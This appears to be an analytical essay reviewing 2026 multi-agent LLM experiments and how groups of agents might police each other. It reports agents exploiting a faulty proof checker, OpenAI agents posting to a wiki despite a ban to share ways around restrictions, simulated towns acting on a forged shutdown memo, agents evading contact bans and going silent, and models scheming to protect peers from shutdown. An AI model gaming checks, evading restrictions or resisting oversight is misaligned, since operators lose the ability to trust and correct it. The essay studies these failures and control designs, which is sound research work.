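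Google DeepMind describes this swarm in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had to prove 71 mathematical problems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents could post on a public board, message one another privately and send complaints to a feedback address. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a library they shared. They were told to write genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get round the checker would earn no credit.

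The checker was simple and fixed in advance. It looked for banned terms, compared pieces of code and ran each proof through Lean, but it did not fully test whether the proof established the intended statement.

In the first 57 minutes, the swarm correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw that let worthless proofs pass. Its work appeared in the library, where other agents studied the method, and some copied it into their own notes or passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the swarm claimed to have solved the other 34 problems, including conjectures that nobody has ever proved. It claimed a solution about every 48 seconds, compared with one every 92 seconds before the discovery.

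Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 472* that nine of the paper's agents ignored the ban and used the cheat, five more hesitated before using it, 24 objected, and 62 never noticed it. So 63% of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat opposed it.

The contest rules put pressure on honest agents. Each problem closed for good once the checker accepted a solution, so an agent working on a real proof could lose the problem to a cheat. The five that gave in had also seen others cheat without penalty. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one of them reasoned that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". This fits Vaid's permission explanation.

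### What the objectors did

Some agents objected to the cheating, though nobody had asked them to watch for it. One, prover-beta, searched the library after losing a hard problem and discovered the false proofs. It warned three other agents privately, filed bug reports, and then refused to prove anything more until the organisers restored the contest's integrity. Another, prover-rho, confirmed that the flaw worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Several objectors proposed a better checker that would test whether a finished proof matched the intended statement.

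The agents that complained could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem, block another agent or impose a penalty. Their complaints went to an address that nobody monitored during the run. If the cheating continued at a steady rate, an organiser who read a complaint and stopped the contest ten minutes after the discovery would have saved about 21 of the 34 problems. The boycott may even have helped the cheating agents, since they had one fewer competitor each time an honest agent stopped work.

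The run shows that agents can object to cheating without being told to, and that their objections can fail. Nobody gave the objectors more power, so the run doesn't show whether they would have succeeded with it. The 100 agents all ran on one model and read the same library, so they don't count as 100 separate tests. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely, but the article gives no count, so the rate can't be estimated from it.

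Some objectors may also have acted more honestly than they would in ordinary work because they thought they were being tested. One of them, prover-phi, suspected that the organisers had planted the open problems to test the agents' alignment.

The researchers do not think fixing the faulty checker would be enough, because they expect cheating agents to find new flaws faster than people can repair them. The run did not test this prediction. In several cases, Hu and colleagues' verifier agents stopped most cheats from leaving the team, so better checking is still worth trying before an operator lets agents punish one another.

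### A misaligned cook

The agents that objected in the swarm were responding to clear cheating. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, by Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), examines a less obvious problem, a teammate that talks cooperatively but does its job badly. The researchers adapted Overcooked, a game in which players make soup together against the clock, for four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini. Two agents fetched ingredients, one chopped them, and one cooked and served. The agents could talk in a shared chat during each 180-second episode, but the game did not pause while they talked.

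In most episodes, the agent that fetched tomatoes had hidden instructions to misbehave in one of three ways, about 30% of the time:

- **The Reneger** promised to do one thing and then did another.
- **The Misallocator** did useful work that belonged to a teammate, and so got in the way.
- **The Disruptor** left half-finished ingredients in inconvenient places, which made the others waste time fetching them.

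The experimenters also ran episodes without a misaligned agent. They used three kitchen layouts and two versions of the other agents' monitoring instructions, with 30 episodes for each combination, for a total of 3 × 4 × 2 × 30 = 720 episodes.

Heo and colleagues separate a team's response into detection (noticing that something is wrong), correction (reorganising the work to deal with it) and calibration (being suspicious enough to catch real faults without disrupting normal work). A team can do well at one and badly at another.

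Teams took longest to detect the Disruptor, first mentioning a problem after an average of 77 actions, compared with 47 for the Reneger and 42 for the Misallocator. A teammate can spot a broken promise by comparing what an agent said with what it did next, but to spot the Disruptor it has to follow ingredients around the kitchen over many steps. Teams with a Disruptor also made the fewest soups, averaging 4.7, compared with 6.0 with a Reneger, 6.3 with a Misallocator and 7.4 with no misaligned agent. The Disruptor was also the slowest to be detected and the most damaging in teams using models from Google and Alibaba.

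When a team's work stalled, a program prompted one of the agents to speak but did not identify the problem. Teams without such prompts might notice fewer problems.

### Naming the agent and the fault together

Nearly every team eventually named the misaligned agent in a message. Far fewer named it and described the fault in the same message, and those that did made more soup. The last column below is calculated from the paper's averages.

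| Misaligned agent | Teams that named it | Teams that named it and the fault in one message | Soups when one message did both | Soups when messages only named it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reneger | 90% | 61% | 6.4 | about 4.8 |
| Misallocator | 88% | 54% | 6.4 | about 5.9 |
| Disruptor | 97% | 31% | 5.0 | about 4.6 |

One useful message about the Reneger was "Player 2, the tomatoes are already in the pot—I'll go serve", which corrected what the team believed about the pot and settled what the speaker would do next. A request for Player 2 to bring a tomato slice did neither. In 64 of 90 episodes with a Disruptor, agents repeated such a request without adding new information.

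The description mattered because the offender followed its hidden instructions whatever the others said, so the team could recover only by working around it. Almost half of the corrections aimed at the Reneger's behaviour were announcements that the speaker would change its own plans. The others needed the offender's name to know whose work they could not rely on, and a description of the fault to know which job to cover. In a slower conversation, one agent could name the offender and another could ask for details, but in the kitchen every extra message took time from cooking.

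The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, since the experimenters did not control which teams sent complete messages. When a kitchen is running well, the team may both make more soup and find faults easier to describe. In the 12% of Reneger episodes where a single message named the agent, described the fault and said what to do, teams averaged 8.7 soups, compared with 7.4 for teams with no misaligned agent. Correcting a misaligned agent is unlikely to raise output above that of teams without one, so this result suggests that the teams sending complete messages were also doing better for other reasons.

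### The cost of suspicion

The stronger monitoring instructions told agents to identify who was causing a breakdown and address that agent directly. In the paper's comparison, these instructions raised output from 2.7 to 4.8 soups with a Disruptor and from 5.0 to 6.5 with a Misallocator, but made no clear difference with a Reneger. When no agent was misaligned, output fell from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Agents mistook ordinary delays for misconduct, and each accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused.

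On these figures, the stronger instructions add 2.1 soups when a Disruptor is present and lose 3.0 when the whole team is sound, so they are worthwhile only if a Disruptor is present in more than about 59% of episodes. The true threshold may be higher. The comparison used 30 pairs of episodes for each condition, but in a larger set of 90 episodes with the weaker instructions, teams with a Disruptor averaged 4.7 soups. The gain almost disappears against that baseline, while the harm to sound teams is large on either set of figures.

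A simulated kitchen with a three-minute limit exaggerates how much talking hurts performance, and in slower work an unnecessary accusation might do little harm. But misaligned members will be far rarer in most real teams than in this experiment, so false accusations would make up a larger share of all accusations.

### Monitored channels in place of bans

The DeepMind researchers argue against keeping agents apart because they think agents without an official way to communicate will set up a secret one, The Indian Express reports. They say operators should instead offer channels that are attractive, structured and open to inspection. In the swarm, the library and messages that spread the cheat also let the objectors find it and warn others.

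Several incidents support the first half of this argument. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their task allowed them to read the internet but not to write to it. They found a way to post anyway, and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI's July agents built a new message board within about two days of losing their first one.

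But a ban can also work, at least on one channel. Activity on the wiki dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out about it, probably because the company stepped in. Official channels do not guarantee good behaviour, since the DeepMind swarm had three and spread its cheat through two of them. No published experiment has compared the same agents with and without an official channel, so the only evidence that providing one prevents secret ones comes from incidents.

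A monitored channel also needs someone who reads it, understands it and has the authority to act. Nobody monitored DeepMind's complaints address during the run. In June, OpenAI staff saw agents using a server as a message board and let the test continue. Agents may also write in ways that people find hard to follow, as METR found with the abbreviations on the July board.

Even so, a channel can provide evidence that would otherwise not exist, such as the price agreement that Anthropic's sellers wrote down in theirs.

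### Penalties, reputations and removal

The researchers' other proposals draw on the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fishing grounds. DeepMind's paper treats the swarm's library as such a resource, because every agent benefits from it and any agent can spoil it. The paper recommends two measures that the researchers did not test in the run: graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated or more serious offences, and collective-choice rules, which let a group's members help make its rules.

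A penalty has to do more than take back what an agent gained by cheating, because some cheating goes undetected. Suppose a cheat earns one point and the group catches half of all cheats. If the group only takes the point back, cheating still earns half a point on average, while an agent stuck on an impossible proof earns nothing without cheating. An extra fine of one point brings the average down to zero, and with any larger fine, cheating loses points on average. If the group catches only a quarter of cheats, the fine has to exceed three points. Better detection therefore allows milder penalties, which also do less harm when the group punishes an innocent agent.

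LLM agents may not weigh points in this way. The closest evidence comes from Vaid, where most agents still copied a teammate's cheat after reading that an audit had penalised that teammate once. An agent that has been penalised itself, or expects a larger penalty next time, might respond more strongly, but the experiment did not test this.

Agents could also keep track of one another's reputations, an idea that does not appear in press accounts of DeepMind's proposals. They would then check an agent's work more carefully if it had a record of cheating. But that record may come from the same faulty test that the agents are cheating on. In the DeepMind swarm, the cheats rose to the top of the leaderboard. Hu and colleagues' orchestrators gave a cheating agent more work than an honest one because more of its code had passed. Basing reputations on hidden tests or later audits would avoid this,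 but they would take longer to build.

The strongest proposal is to let agents cut off an offender. It responds to what the objectors lacked. Clark quotes the paper as saying that they had no way to dispute claims, remove fraudulent submissions or sanction the agents responsible. A mistake would do much more harm with some of these powers than with others. An organiser can restore a wrongly frozen proof a few minutes later, but if agents permanently delete an innocent agent, its unfinished work and memory may be lost. Enforced permissions could limit agents to freezing proofs.

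### A group that believes a false claim

Emergence AI ran a simulation in the summer of 2026 in which agents could remove one another. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and then voted to "kill" a peer. Barkley does not say what the false information was, how many votes there were or which model was involved, so the case shows only that such a vote can happen.

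Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight simulated towns with ten agents each. All the agents in a town ran on the same model, except in one mixed town. Agents earned credits for work that the others voted to approve, and used the credits to top up their energy. The simulation permanently deleted any agent whose energy stayed at zero for 24 hours. The designers built in tools for theft and arson. They then sent the towns fraudulent messages and a forged official memo, and later offered the agents a hacked tool for reading one another's private diaries.

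As in the kitchen, agents noticed the problem with the fraudulent messages but did not always act accordingly. Inc. Russia reports that in all seven towns that lasted long enough to receive the messages, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. Some agents still engaged with the harmful content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried the link again about 46 hours after the attack had ended.

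The forged memo claimed that human lawmakers were about to shut down advanced AI systems, including the towns. No town checked it before acting. In the Gemini town, agents passed a law to preserve their heritage within 78 minutes and approved several more changes to their constitution over the next five days. Some DeepSeek agents did check, and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to issue a correction.

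A change to a town's constitution needed the support of at least 70% of its living agents. A high threshold protects a group against independent mistakes, but much less against shared ones. Suppose a group of ten removes a member when at least seven of the other nine vote for it. If each voter independently has a 10% chance of misjudging an innocent agent, the chance of a wrongful removal is about 3 in a million. If all nine hear the same false story and each has an 80% chance of believing it, the chance is about 74%. Before removing a member, a group therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a log that agents cannot edit, more than it needs extra votes.

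These results need independent support. Emergence is a start-up that develops AI agents and, according to Barkley, helps small businesses build applications with AI, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the risks and remedies. Each model was also tested alone in only one town, so the differences between towns could come from chance events early in the run. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who all work at Emergence and describe an earlier version of the platform, argue that short tests miss behaviour that develops over weeks. That is a good reason to run long simulations, but they are expensive to repeat, and without repeated runs nobody can tell whether an outcome is typical.

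One episode also complicates the case for official channels. Agents in the Claude town decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation and kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban. When the experimenters finally cut off outside contact, the agents took a "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages, so an overseer who relied on those messages would have lost most of the evidence.

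### Enforcers that side with the offender

A group may also fail to punish an agent that deserves it. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes tests of seven leading models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz. The findings suggest that an agent supervising others may assess them inaccurately if it thinks a poor review could get them shut down. This form of peer-preservation is one reason to prefer graduated sanctions, since a supervisor might hide a small offence if the penalty were deletion but report it if the penalty were a lost point. Nobody has tested whether lighter penalties have this effect. Not every agent protects its peers. For example, prover-beta demanded that the organisers disqualify the cheats.

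Votes can also become a formality. In Emergence's earlier simulation, released in May, the agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and agreed 98% of the time, according to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. The researchers called this "rubber-stamp" conformity. Such high agreement doesn't show that the agents would reject a bad proposal. It also doesn't prove that they voted carelessly, because the proposals may have been sensible and the town recorded no crimes.

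It can also be hard to tell enforcers from offenders. In the DeepMind swarm, at least two of the agents that reported the flaw and suggested repairs had also used it to cheat. Such an agent can give a useful technical report and still be a poor choice to judge its peers. In the kitchen, the Misallocator defended itself by claiming that the disputed work was part of its job, which shifted the team's attention from its conduct to roles.

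The voting rule determines which of these dangers is greater. With a 70% threshold, the 24 DeepMind objectors could not have removed any false proofs, even if only the 38 agents that knew about the cheat had voted. With a threshold of 20 votes, the objectors could have removed false proofs without help, but the 14 cheats could not have removed honest ones. With a threshold of ten, the cheats could have removed honest proofs too. An operator would have to set the threshold before knowing how many agents would cheat and how many would object.
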